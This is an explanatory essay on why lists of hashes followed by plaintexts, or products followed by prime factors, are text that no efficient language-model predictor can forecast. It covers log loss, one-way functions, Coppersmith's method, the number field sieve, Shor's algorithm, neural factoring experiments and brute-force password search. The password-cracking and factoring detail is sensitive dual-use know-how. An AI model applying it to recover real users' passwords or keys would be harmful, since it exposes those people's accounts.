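# Hashes, ciphertexts and factorizations as text that no efficient predictor can forecast

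## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. In training, it receives a passage and guesses the next word. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains. Because most of the training text comes from people, many readers infer that the model can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. Reproducing human writing perfectly would seem to require only human ability. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes this as a common argument, which usually sets the limit at the ability of the smartest human author.

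Some objections to the inference are modest. In January 2023 ChristianKl, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, which begins with an example from Francis Galton. At a fair in 1906 Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Individual errors had largely cancelled out, and ChristianKl argues that a model trained on many writers can cancel their errors in the same way. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) adds a case in which two people know different regions of a subject. A computer that learns to predict both people's answers matches each person in the region they know and does better than either in the region between. Both replies slightly raise the limit on what a model can do, though in ChristianKl's argument the model is still limited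 to the wisdom of the crowd.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a short post dated 8 April, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the Internet. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's language models.) He argues that the difficulty of this task is not capped at human intelligence, because a person can easily write some text that almost nothing could predict.

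One of his examples is a list of triples, each consisting of a product of two prime numbers followed by those primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and then multiplied them, which is quick even for enormous numbers. Nobody has published an efficient method for recovering the primes from a large product, at least on ordinary computers. His other example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash is the short, fixed-length output of a public function that scrambles an input, such as a password or a sentence, into a string of characters with no visible relation to it. Anyone can compute the hash from the plaintext. Going the other way means finding a preimage, an input that produces the given hash, and for a good hash function the only known general method is to try candidates until one fits.

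*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concedes that GPT will not manage the factoring task for primes of any significant size. The examples are meant to distinguish producing a realistic specimen of some text from predicting a particular specimen. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by comparing GPT with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of programs in which one makes samples and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Even if the judging program can compute hashes, the sample-maker can fool it every time by making up a plaintext, hashing it, and writing the hash down first. A predictor is instead given the hash of a plaintext that somebody else chose, and only that plaintext counts as correct.

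Ordinary text shows a milder form of the same asymmetry, since people who write English easily are not necessarily good at predicting what someone else wrote. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that human subjects were consistently worse at guessing the next piece of text than even Fairseq-125M, a small model roughly the size and quality of the first GPT.

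The hash example is older than the April post. It appears in a comment under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, which ChristianKl published on 17 January 2023. The comment claims that arbitrarily good prediction of human text can require arbitrarily high superhuman intelligence, and its first example is the list of hashes and plaintexts. Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the comment. A later participant in the thread calls the task "Eliezer's problem", and one reply repeats an answer to a similar statement he had made on Twitter that day. It is unclear whether the tweet or the comment came first.

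A commenter in that thread defends the demonstrations as "folk theorems, not conjectures", arguing that any limit on the resulting system comes from the training process and not from the quantity that training reduces. The argument is therefore about what the task would reward, and it doesn't predict that a model will earn that reward. Critics answer that the best possible performance on a task, which no model can reach, reveals little about the systems people actually build. The argument also covers only prediction, and developers now also train models in several other ways. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the question of a model trained only to predict human text had become academic.

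### Next-token prediction and log loss

Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each possible next token in a text, given all the text before it. Tokens may be words, parts of words or single characters. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a predictor that raises its estimate for one token has to lower its estimates for others.

Log loss scores a prediction by the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/8 gives 3 bits. The loss is zero if the prediction gave the correct token probability 1, and infinite if it gave a wrong token probability 1, because the correct token then had probability zero. This is why confident guessing is a bad policy for a predictor that has no information.

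The losses on successive tokens add up. If three tokens in a row have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) is also 6. The total loss on a passage is therefore the log loss on the whole passage treated as a single outcome, however finely it is divided into tokens.

The most familiar hashes are 64 hexadecimal digits long, and each digit is one of sixteen symbols (0 to 9 and a to f). A predictor with no information about the digits can do no better than give each symbol a probability of 1/16. Its loss is then 4 bits per digit, or 256 bits for the whole hash, which is equivalent to giving equal probability to all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible strings.

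### Ideal loss and achievable loss

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a source prints A three quarters of the time and B one quarter of the time, with each letter independent of the ones before it. A predictor that gives both letters probability 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1 bit per letter. One that gives A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4 loses about 0.415 bits on every A and 2 bits on every B, for an average of about 0.811 bits per letter. No predictor can have a lower average loss on this source, however much computation it uses.

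That floor is the ideal loss: the lowest average log loss of any predictor with unlimited computation. It equals the Shannon entropy of the source, named after Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. If the source produces token *x* with probability *P*(*x*) and the predictor assigns it *Q*(*x*), then

average log loss = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *Q*(*x*) = *H*(*P*) + *D*(*P*‖*Q*).

Here *H*(*P*) is the entropy, −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*), and *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between *P* and *Q*. It is never negative and is zero only when *P* and *Q* agree. In a text of many tokens, the same formula applies at each position, with probabilities that depend on all earlier tokens. The divergence is the predictor's excess loss, its average log loss minus the ideal loss. In the example with A and B, the predictor that gives both letters equal probability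 has an excess loss of 0.189 bits per letter.

Ideal loss assumes that the predictor has the true probabilities of the source and unlimited computation to work out what they imply. Achievable loss replaces the unlimited computation with a stated limit, and is the lowest average log loss of any predictor within that limit. The limit has to be stated because a different one can give a different value. Achievable loss can never fall below ideal loss.

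The usual limit in the theory of computation is polynomial time, so an efficient predictor is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the text. For a text of length *n*, it might take *n*² or *n*³ steps, but not 2ⁿ. At *n* = 256, *n*³ is about 17 million steps, which a laptop can complete in well under a second, while 2ⁿ is the 78-digit number mentioned earlier.

Actual language models face a tighter limit, because they do a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Yudkowsky says GPT-4 gets 200 serial steps, "or however many layers it's got", and points out that a person may spend an hour on a rap battle whose next word the model has to predict on the fly.

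### One-way functions

The gap between ideal and achievable loss can be large only if a text determines facts that no efficient predictor can extract from it. What cryptographers call one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, would supply such facts. An inverter for a function *f* receives only the output *f*(*x*) for an input *x* of *n* random bits, and it succeeds if it finds any input that gives this output. The function is one-way if it can be computed efficiently but every efficient inverter, including those that make random choices, has a negligible chance of success. Negligible means that the chance shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every higher power of 1/*n* as *n* grows.

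Two features of this definition matter for prediction. It describes what happens as inputs get longer, but a standard hash function has an output of one fixed length. For a hash in everyday use, it makes more sense to compare the work an inversion takes with a fixed budget, such as all the computers in the world running for a century. The definition also lets the inverter return any preimage, whereas a predictor has to put its probability on the text that really follows. Where several plaintexts share a hash, the predictor must estimate how likely a person is to have written each one.

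Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the open problem of P versus NP, by showing that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Multiplication of large primes and the standard hash functions are candidates that have long resisted attack. The claim that no efficient predictor can forecast such text therefore rests on the failure of known methods and a widely held conjecture that undiscovered methods would fail too.

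### Why order matters

A GPT-type language model reads from left to right. At each position it assigns probabilities to the next token using only the earlier text, and it cannot revise them once that token has appeared.

The lines "89, 97, 8633" and "8633, 89, 97" contain the same fact, that 89 times 97 is 8,633, but the second is harder to predict. In the first line the product comes last, so a predictor only has to multiply. In the second, it has to factor 8,633 to get the 89, which trial division can do for numbers this small. If the primes have several hundred digits, the multiplication is still easy, but no published efficient method can do the factoring.

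Ideal loss takes no notice of the change. For any two pieces of text *X* and *Y*, the entropy of the pair satisfies

*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y* given *X*) = *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*X* given *Y*),

so a predictor with unlimited computation has the same total loss in both directions. Achievable loss can differ enormously. When the plaintext comes first, a predictor able to run the hash function drives the loss on the 64 digits to zero. When the hash comes first and the plaintext is hard to guess, the same digits cost an efficient predictor about 256 bits, and the plaintext is still to come.

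The writer does the same work in both cases. Someone compiling a list of hashes starts from the plaintexts and can print either column first. Ordinary writing also often puts results before what led to them. For example, a scientific paper opens with an abstract, and the record of a chess game may give the winner before the moves. Cryptography is the extreme case, where swapping two columns turns a trivial prediction into one that nobody can make.

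### Three sources of unpredictability

Text can be hard to predict because it is truly random, because the predictor lacks necessary facts, or because the predictor has the facts but would need too much computation to derive the text from them. The results look alike to a reader, who would see both a page of dice rolls and a page of hashes as noise.

Randomness, missing facts and computational difficulty all make text hard to predict, but they differ in what would reduce the loss. If someone rolls a fair die and writes down the number, the loss is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits a roll, and neither more computation nor more reading will reduce it. A participant in the thread under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* argues that scientific papers report facts which earlier papers do not determine, and gives the example of a description of a newly found species of bacteria.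 More computation won't supply the missing facts, but looking at the bacteria would. When a hash is followed by its plaintext, no further observation is necessary, because the function is public and enough computation would find the plaintext from the hash, or at least narrow it to a few candidates. Randomness and missing facts both raise the ideal loss. Computational difficulty raises only the achievable loss, and lists of hashes and of factored products are pure examples of it.

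Most of Yudkowsky's other examples mix content that a reasoner could work out in advance with content that it couldn't. He mentions the results sections of scientific papers, news stories, human slips, and a mind that can assign 20% probability to the next nonsense word a person makes up. Participants in the thread disagree about how much of a results section a powerful enough reasoner could have worked out beforehand. One counters the bacteria example with Darwin, who correctly deduced from an orchid's peculiar shape that a moth with a long proboscis must exist. The reply is that a lot of the world is random and that much important science consists of finding what nobody expected. Neither side has a way to measure how much of a future paper the existing literature already settles.

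Another participant in the thread observes that one can check an answer to the hash problem without knowing it beforehand, because anyone with a candidate plaintext can hash it and compare. A factorization can likewise be checked with a single multiplication. These texts are artificial and probably rare, but they let a reader establish that the answer was already in the text and that the predictor lacked the computation to find it.

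## Products followed by their prime factors

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its smaller prime factor, then its larger one, and a predictor has learned this format from the earlier lines. The next line reads "8051, 83, 97". Once 8051 has appeared, the ideal loss on the rest of the line is zero, because no other pair of primes multiplies to 8051 and the format fixes their order.

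A predictor that cannot factor 8,051 has to spread its probability over the possible primes. The smaller factor is at most the square root of 8,051, about 89.7, and there are 24 primes below that. If the predictor gives each of them a probability of 1/24, its loss on the first factor is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. When each digit is a separate token, the loss is about 3.6 bits on the 8, since only two of the 24 primes (83 and 89) begin with 8, and 1 bit on the 3. The comma after it adds no loss, and neither does 97, which is 8,051 divided by 83.

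Simple arithmetic reduces the loss slightly. The product ends in 1, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and its digits add up to 14, so 3 doesn't either. That leaves 21 primes and a loss of 4.4 bits. Trying the primes in turn removes the loss completely after 23 divisions. None of this would be necessary if the product came last. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss this effect of order in general terms in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

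Trial division soon becomes impractical as the numbers grow. Users of the encryption system RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, publish a product of two primes and keep the primes secret. The product now normally has at least 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, so each prime has about 1,024 bits. Roughly one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, which leaves about 2¹⁰¹³ candidates, so a predictor that guesses blindly has a loss of about 1,013 bits on the first factor. This is 3.28 bits for each of the factor's 309 or so digits, compared with 3.32 for a random digit, so the predictor does hardly better than it would on noise. Taking the size of the product into account usually lowers the total by only a couple of bits. The second factor again adds nothing to the loss, because the predictor can find it by division, which takes a computer almost no time even at this length.

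The whole line has an ideal loss of roughly 2,025 bits, all of it from the product. The primes were chosen at random, and no amount of computation can predict them before the product appears.

### Half of a factor is enough

An efficient predictor can do much better than 1,013 bits. In 1996 the cryptographer Don Coppersmith published a method for finding small solutions to certain equations, and it applies to factoring. The theorem, as stated in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), is that anyone who has at least the leading half of the bits of either prime can recover the rest in polynomial time.

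The prime can be written as *p* = *a* + *x*, where *a* consists of the 512 known leading bits followed by zeros and *x* is the unknown rest. Both the product *n* and *a* + *x* are multiples of *p*, so multiplying such expressions together gives many polynomials in *x* whose values are multiples of a high power of *p*. Coppersmith's method uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, to search for a combination of these polynomials with very small coefficients. At the true *x*, the value of this combination is a multiple of the power of *p* but smaller than that power, so it must be zero. This gives an ordinary polynomial equation for *x*, which a computer can solve quickly. If noticeably fewer than half the bits are known, *x* can be so large that the value is no longer guaranteed to be smaller than the power of *p*.

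The predictor therefore has a loss of about one bit on each of the first 512 bits of the factor, except the first, which is always 1. After about 155 decimal digits, it can compute the rest of the factor, so the loss drops to zero even though the remaining digits still look random to a reader. The total loss is about 511 bits, roughly half that of the blind guess.

More computation can reduce the loss further. After 472 bits of the factor, for example, a predictor could try all 2⁴⁰ ways of filling in the next 40 bits and run Coppersmith's method on each. Only the right one leads to a factor, so the loss stops 40 bits sooner. But each further bit removed doubles the work, and removing all 511 bits would take about 2⁵¹¹ runs, which is far more computation than factoring the product directly.

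### The number field sieve

The number 8,051 is easy to factor because it is 49 less than 8,100, so it equals 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. For most large products *n*, two squares that differ by exactly *n* are hard to find. However, it is usually enough to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of *n*, and these can be built by multiplying smaller numbers together.

The number 1,649 can be factored using the squares of 41 and 43, which exceed it by 32 and 200. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder after division by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. It divides neither 34 nor 194, so it shares a factor with each of them, and those factors are 17 and 97.

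The number field sieve, the fastest published method for large numbers on ordinary computers, does the same thing on an enormous scale. It starts with two polynomials that share a root modulo *n*, chosen to keep the numbers in later steps relatively small. A long search called sieving then collects relations, in which the numbers factor entirely into small primes, as 32 and 200 do. Finally, linear algebra picks out a set of relations in which every small prime occurs an even number of times, which makes the product a square.

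O'Donoghue and colleagues give its running time as

exp[(1.923 + *o*(1)) × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)],

where *o*(1) stands for a term that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This is much less than exponential in the number of digits but still more than any polynomial. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* puts the work at about 2⁸⁰ operations for a 1024-bit product and 2¹¹² for a 2048-bit one, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about four billion. In core-years, meaning years of work by a single processor core, the 1024-bit figure comes to between 500,000 and a million, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

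As a predictor's compute limit rises, its loss would fall slowly and then drop sharply. With the methods described so far, a predictor limited to 2¹⁰⁰ operations would still have a loss of more than 400 bits on the first factor of a 2048-bit product, while one limited to 2¹¹² operations would have no loss on it.

No one knows whether an efficient predictor can achieve a loss below 511 bits. Anyone can turn a predictor into a factoring method by drawing factors at random according to its probabilities and checking each one by division. If its loss on a factor is *L* bits, the right answer turns up about once in 2^*L* draws, so a loss of only 20 bits would mean success after about a million draws. If factoring a 2048-bit product takes 2¹¹² operations, a predictor that needs 2³⁰ operations for each draw can't have a loss much below 82 bits. A predictor with a loss between 82 and 511 bits might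 therefore exist without making factoring any easier than people now believe. The conjecture that factoring has no efficient method guarantees even less, only that the loss must eventually outgrow every multiple of the logarithm of the product's length.

The sieve's estimated running time rests on unproven assumptions. The best rigorous bound dated from 1992, when Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a weaker one, with exponents of 1/2 instead of 1/3 and 2/3. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic in November 2026 with a claimed proof of a bound that has the sieve's exponents, though the result still needed checking. The constant in the new bound is 105, compared with 1.923 for the sieve. At 2,048 bits, the guaranteed time is therefore longer than it would take to try every possible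 factor, so the result would matter only for vastly larger numbers.

### How far factoring has got

In 1991 RSA Security published a series of products as a public challenge. A French and American team factored one of them, RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits (829 bits), in February 2020. The computation took 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). That record stood for more than six years and was then broken twice within a month.

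Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, said he would expect this to take roughly three times as much work as RSA-250, which is close to what the running-time formula gives. Lu used the number field sieve, and AI coding agents helped him move the software to graphics processors (GPUs) and tune it. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* lists 643 GPU-days for choosing the polynomials, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for the linear algebra. Sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, and the linear algebra used a matrix with about 656 million rows. Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000.

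Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with help from the company's model Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026). O'Donoghue and colleagues describe this as the largest publicly acknowledged factorization. Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, as Cook notes in *New RSA number factored*, so RSA-896, which has 896 bits, is only slightly longer than RSA-260. Without its *o*(1) term, the formula implies that factoring a 2048-bit product would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

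Small products, however, can now be factored quickly. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which uses a simpler sieve, factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Guessing one of its factors blindly would incur a loss of nearly 160 bits. A predictor given a minute on such a GPU for each line could therefore predict the factors in a list of 100-digit products with no loss, though that is far more computation than a language model uses for a token. Each product may also take less computation when it is part of a long list. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind improved a method for factoring many numbers of the same length together, and cut the average computation for each additional 1024-bit number to a thirtieth of what earlier techniques needed.

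A model could also recall a product's factors if they are already on the web. The day after Lu's success, Gudipati (2026) posted the larger factor of RSA-260 in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, and a model that has memorised that page could recite the number without factoring anything.

All these estimates assume that nobody has found a fundamentally better method, but in November 2026 rumours circulated that somebody had. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had repeatedly heard of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not know how reliable the reports were, and he later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. By the end of the month, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that an AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA, but Freedom Bunker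 notes that no laboratory had publicly claimed to have done so.

Any polynomial-time factoring algorithm would let an efficient predictor reduce its loss on the factors to zero, but the algorithm might still be useless for predicting real text. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm that takes *b*¹⁰ operations on a *b*-bit number. For 2,048 bits, that is about 2¹¹⁰ (1.3 × 10³³) operations, nearly as many as the number field sieve needs. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would take 41 million years.

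### Quantum computers

What counts as efficient also depends on the kind of computer. In the mid-1990s the mathematician Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers, which can hold a superposition, or combination, of many states.

The algorithm turns factoring into finding a period. If *a* shares no factor with *n*, the remainders of *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on after division by *n* eventually repeat. With *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then 2 again, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and 4² leaves a remainder of 1. So 15 divides 4² − 1², which is again a difference of two squares. It equals (4 − 1)(4 + 1), which gives the factors 3 and 5. Some choices of *a* don't work, and one then tries another.

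The period for a 2048-bit product is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can compute the remainders for a huge range of exponents in one superposition, but measuring it directly would reveal only one of them, at random. Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains that the superposition has to be mapped onto a simpler state before measurement. Shor's algorithm does this with the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the parts of the superposition interfere so that a measurement gives information about the period.

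Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, worked out a detailed design that factors a product of *b* bits using slightly more than 3*b* logical qubits, which are quantum bits protected against errors, and about 0.3*b*³ operations of the most resource-intensive type. At 2,048 bits, that is about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion operations. Each logical qubit needs many noisy physical ones, and the design uses 20 million physical qubits for eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under a million physical qubits. Oded Regev had meanwhile found a variant of Shor's algorithm in which the number of quantum operations grows more slowly with the size of the product, though Ekerå told Quanta Magazine that beating existing designs in practice would take further work.

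No existing quantum computer is close to this size, and O'Donoghue and colleagues place such machines far in the future. But an efficient predictor running on one would have no loss on the factors. The text and its ideal loss would be the same, so the gap on this kind of text exists only for ordinary computers.

### Neural networks trained to factor

Several groups have trained neural networks directly on factoring, and so far the networks have mostly learned what can be inferred from a number's size. A network might still conceivably find a factoring method that mathematicians have missed.

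*Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization* (Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Bārzdiņš, 2023) cites an earlier network that factored 37% of 20-bit numbers, and presents a diffusion model that factors larger ones. The model starts with random bits for both factors and corrects them over thousands of steps. Unlike a language model, it can go back and change any bit. It factored 98% of 32-bit numbers within 8,192 steps and 31% of 40-bit numbers within 16,384. Its upper limit was around 56 bits. None of the primes in the test had appeared in training, so the model wasn't recalling them.

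These success rates are less impressive when compared with simple search. The program checked the product at every step and stopped if it was right, so each step was also a guess. There are 6,542 primes below 2¹⁶, so dividing a 32-bit number with two 16-bit factors by each of them would succeed every time, in fewer than 8,192 steps. For 40-bit numbers, dividing by 16,384 primes picked at random from the 82,025 below 2²⁰ would find one of the two factors about 36% of the time, slightly more often than the network did. Freivalds and colleagues note that a standard algorithm factors a 56-bit number in about 0.03 seconds. When the network started from nearly pure noise, it could predict only the lowest and highest bits of the factors. The lowest bit is always 1 because the factors are odd, and the highest follows from the size of the product.

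Blake (2023), in *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer*, gave a network the easier task of answering a yes-or-no question about the ratio of the two primes. It was right 72% of the time, though Blake had expected it to do no better than chance. If the two answers are equally common, each prediction gives about 0.15 bits of information, compared with the hundreds of bits in a large prime. Blake suspected that some known but obscure property of such products might explain the result and asked others to replicate it. Size is one possible explanation, since a product close to the maximum for two primes of a given length can only come from primes of nearly equal size.

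O'Donoghue and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, ran the largest of these experiments, with diffusion models of up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They showed each model a product together with its two factors, hid a stretch of bits in each factor, and trained the model to fill them in. At test time both factors were hidden completely. Accuracy rose with the number of correction steps, but it fell steeply with the length of the product:

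| Length of the product | Factored with 1,024 steps | Factored with 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 40 bits | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 68 bits | 0% | 0% |

For the 30-bit products, 16,384 steps is also the number of trial divisions by odd numbers that would guarantee success. Repetition helped the models somewhat too, since only 3,512 primes have 15 bits or fewer and training at that size went through all the available pairs about 266 times. Although the test products were new, their prime factors had appeared in training.

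Low training loss was a poor sign of factoring ability. A model can copy the visible bits and, given the beginning of one factor, find the beginning of the other by long division. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated that such local arithmetic alone brings the average loss down to about 0.38 bits per bit of the factors. No model with a loss above that level factored anything. The training needed to get below it doubled with every bit added to the factors, as does the work of a brute-force search. The group concluded that the models had found no polynomial or sub-exponential method and were doing something close to learned brute force.

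The paper also reports factoring a 68-bit number with the help of Coppersmith's method. The 12-billion-parameter model made one guess at the factors of each of 15,523 such products. If a guess had the first 18 of a factor's 34 bits right, Coppersmith's method could supply the other 16, and this happened once. Uniform guessing would have averaged 0.24 successes, and randomly picking pairs of numbers with about the right product would have averaged 0.62, so a single success is weak evidence of any skill. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute it to a lucky draw from a model that had learned the likely sizes of the factors.

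The shorter matches are a better measure of the model's ability to predict factors. It got at least the first ten bits of a factor right in 189 cases, compared with about 61 expected from uniform guessing and 152 from guessing pairs with approximately the right product. It therefore did about three times as well as uniform guessing, an advantage of about 1.6 bits, but all except about 0.3 bits of this came from using the approximate size of the product. After the fourth bit, each additional bit roughly halved the number of guesses that were still correct, as would happen if the bits were guessed at random.

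## Hashes followed by their plaintexts

Coppersmith's method and the number field sieve exploit structure in products of primes. Cryptographers try to design hash functions that have no usable structure. The most familiar one, SHA-256, takes an input of almost any length and scrambles it through many rounds of simple bit operations. Its output is always 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits.

Preimage resistance is the difficulty of inverting a hash. With SHA-256, each guess at an input has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of matching a given hash.

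A tiny change to the input should also change about half of the output bits. In standard text encoding, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit. Their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3 and differ in 125 of the 256 bits, about as many as two random strings would. A guess with one wrong letter therefore produces a hash no closer to the target than the hash of nonsense, so each test rules out one candidate and gives no hint about the others. There is also no counterpart to Coppersmith's method, so someone who knows the first 64 bits of a random 128-bit key still has 2⁶⁴ possibilities to search.

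Cryptographers have found serious flaws in some older hash functions. But after more than twenty years of public scrutiny of SHA-256, they have published no practical method for finding preimages that is faster than trial and error.

### Where such text occurs

People sometimes publish a hash as a commitment, to prove later that they knew or predicted something at the time. For example, a forecaster can hash a sentence stating the forecast, post the hash, and release the sentence after the event. Readers can then hash the sentence and compare the result with the posted hash. This works only if the forecaster can't prepare two different forecasts with the same hash, a property called collision resistance. If the forecaster adds the sentence below the hash on the same page, the page contains a hash followed by its plaintext.

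A commitment conceals little if the plaintext is easy to guess. Anyone who knows that the sentence is either "Party A will win" or "Party B will win" can hash both and see which matches. Careful authors therefore add a long random string to the sentence before hashing it.

Lists of hashed passwords are another source. Websites usually store a hash of each password. When a file of these hashes leaks, people try to recover the passwords, and some publish each hash beside the password they found. The passwords in these lists are easier to predict than those in the leaked file as a whole, because the lists include only passwords that somebody managed to recover. Other lists come from people who hashed a dictionary of common passwords to look up hashes later. Their plaintexts are also easy to guess, unlike the random string in a commitment.

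Tom Shlomi, replying to Yudkowsky, extends the idea to texts that list the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs. He says that a predictor trained on these texts would, if it became good enough, be an NP-oracle, a hypothetical device that solves any problem whose solutions are quick to check. He thinks limits on training and architecture would almost certainly keep GPT-9 from becoming one.

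### The loss from brute-force search

Yudkowsky writes that nobody can predict pairs of hashes and plaintexts without cracking the hash algorithm. This is true of random keys but too strong for passwords, which a predictor can guess without cracking the algorithm. The number of guesses it needs depends on the plaintext's entropy, which is the ideal loss on the plaintext without the hash.

Suppose the plaintext is one of 2^*k* equally likely strings, so that its entropy is *k* bits, and no two of them share a hash. A predictor that does no searching gives each string a probability of 1/2^*k* and has a loss of *k* bits. Now suppose that, before the plaintext begins, it hashes *T* of the strings and compares the results with the hash on the page. The right string is among them with probability *T*/2^*k*, and in that case the predictor knows the plaintext and has no loss. Otherwise it has ruled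 out *T* strings and must divide its probability among the remaining 2^*k* − *T*, for a loss of log₂(2^*k* − *T*). The average is

(1 − *T*/2^*k*) × log₂(2^*k* − *T*) bits.

With *k* = 40 and *T* = 2³⁹, the predictor tests half the strings. Its loss is zero half of the time and 39 bits otherwise, an average of 19.5 bits. A modern graphics card computes roughly 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so this search takes about half a minute, and testing all the strings, which would remove the loss, takes about a minute.

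With *k* = 128 and *T* = 2⁶⁰, the predictor does two million times as much work but finds the key with a probability of only 2⁻⁶⁸. Its average loss is still within 10⁻¹⁸ bits of 128 bits.

Almost all of the improvement comes from the chance of finding the correct string. Ruling out wrong strings lowers the average loss by at most about 0.53 bits, however many the predictor tests. Each test therefore lowers the average loss by about *k*/2^*k* bits, which is 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits for a 40-bit plaintext and 4 × 10⁻³⁷ bits for a 128-bit key.

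This calculation assumes that the predictor does all its testing before the plaintext begins. It can do better by waiting, because each character that appears rules out most of the remaining candidates without any testing. Suppose the plaintext is a 128-bit key written as 32 hexadecimal digits, and the predictor can run 2⁶⁰ tests. It loses 4 bits on each of the first 17 digits. The remaining 15 digits have 2⁶⁰ possibilities, so it can test them all and predict the rest of the key with no loss. Its total loss is 68 bits instead of 128.

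A predictor that waits until *T* tests can cover the remaining possibilities has a total loss of about *k* − log₂ *T* bits on a random *k*-bit key, so each doubling of its work saves one more bit. If trial and error is the best attack, no predictor can do much better. As with factoring, drawing plaintexts according to a better predictor's probabilities would find keys faster than trial and error does. Limited computation therefore helps almost entirely at the end of the key. A thousand tests save about ten bits, all on the last two or three digits.

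### Passwords and random keys

People choose some passwords more often than others, so a sensible search starts with the most common ones. If the tested passwords have total probability *q*, the average loss is (1 − *q*) times the entropy of the remaining passwords. The formula for equally likely strings is the special case *q* = *T*/2^*k*.

Suppose 60% of users pick a password from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally popular ones, and the other 40% use a random string with 80 bits of entropy. Before any search, the best possible loss is about 45 bits: 1 bit for which kind of password it is, 12 for the popular ones (60% of 20) and 32 for the random ones (40% of 80). A graphics card can test the whole list in well under a thousandth of a second. That lowers the best possible loss to 32 bits, and the next trillion tests reduce it by less than a billionth of a bit.

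Websites can make the search take more computation. Many add a random string called a salt to each password before hashing it, and store the salt beside the hash. A predictor could otherwise hash each common password once and check the results against every line of a list, but with salts it has to repeat the search for each line. Some sites also use deliberately slow hash functions, which can make each test take many thousands of times as much computation. Neither measure makes a password less common, so a predictor with unlimited computation would be unaffected.

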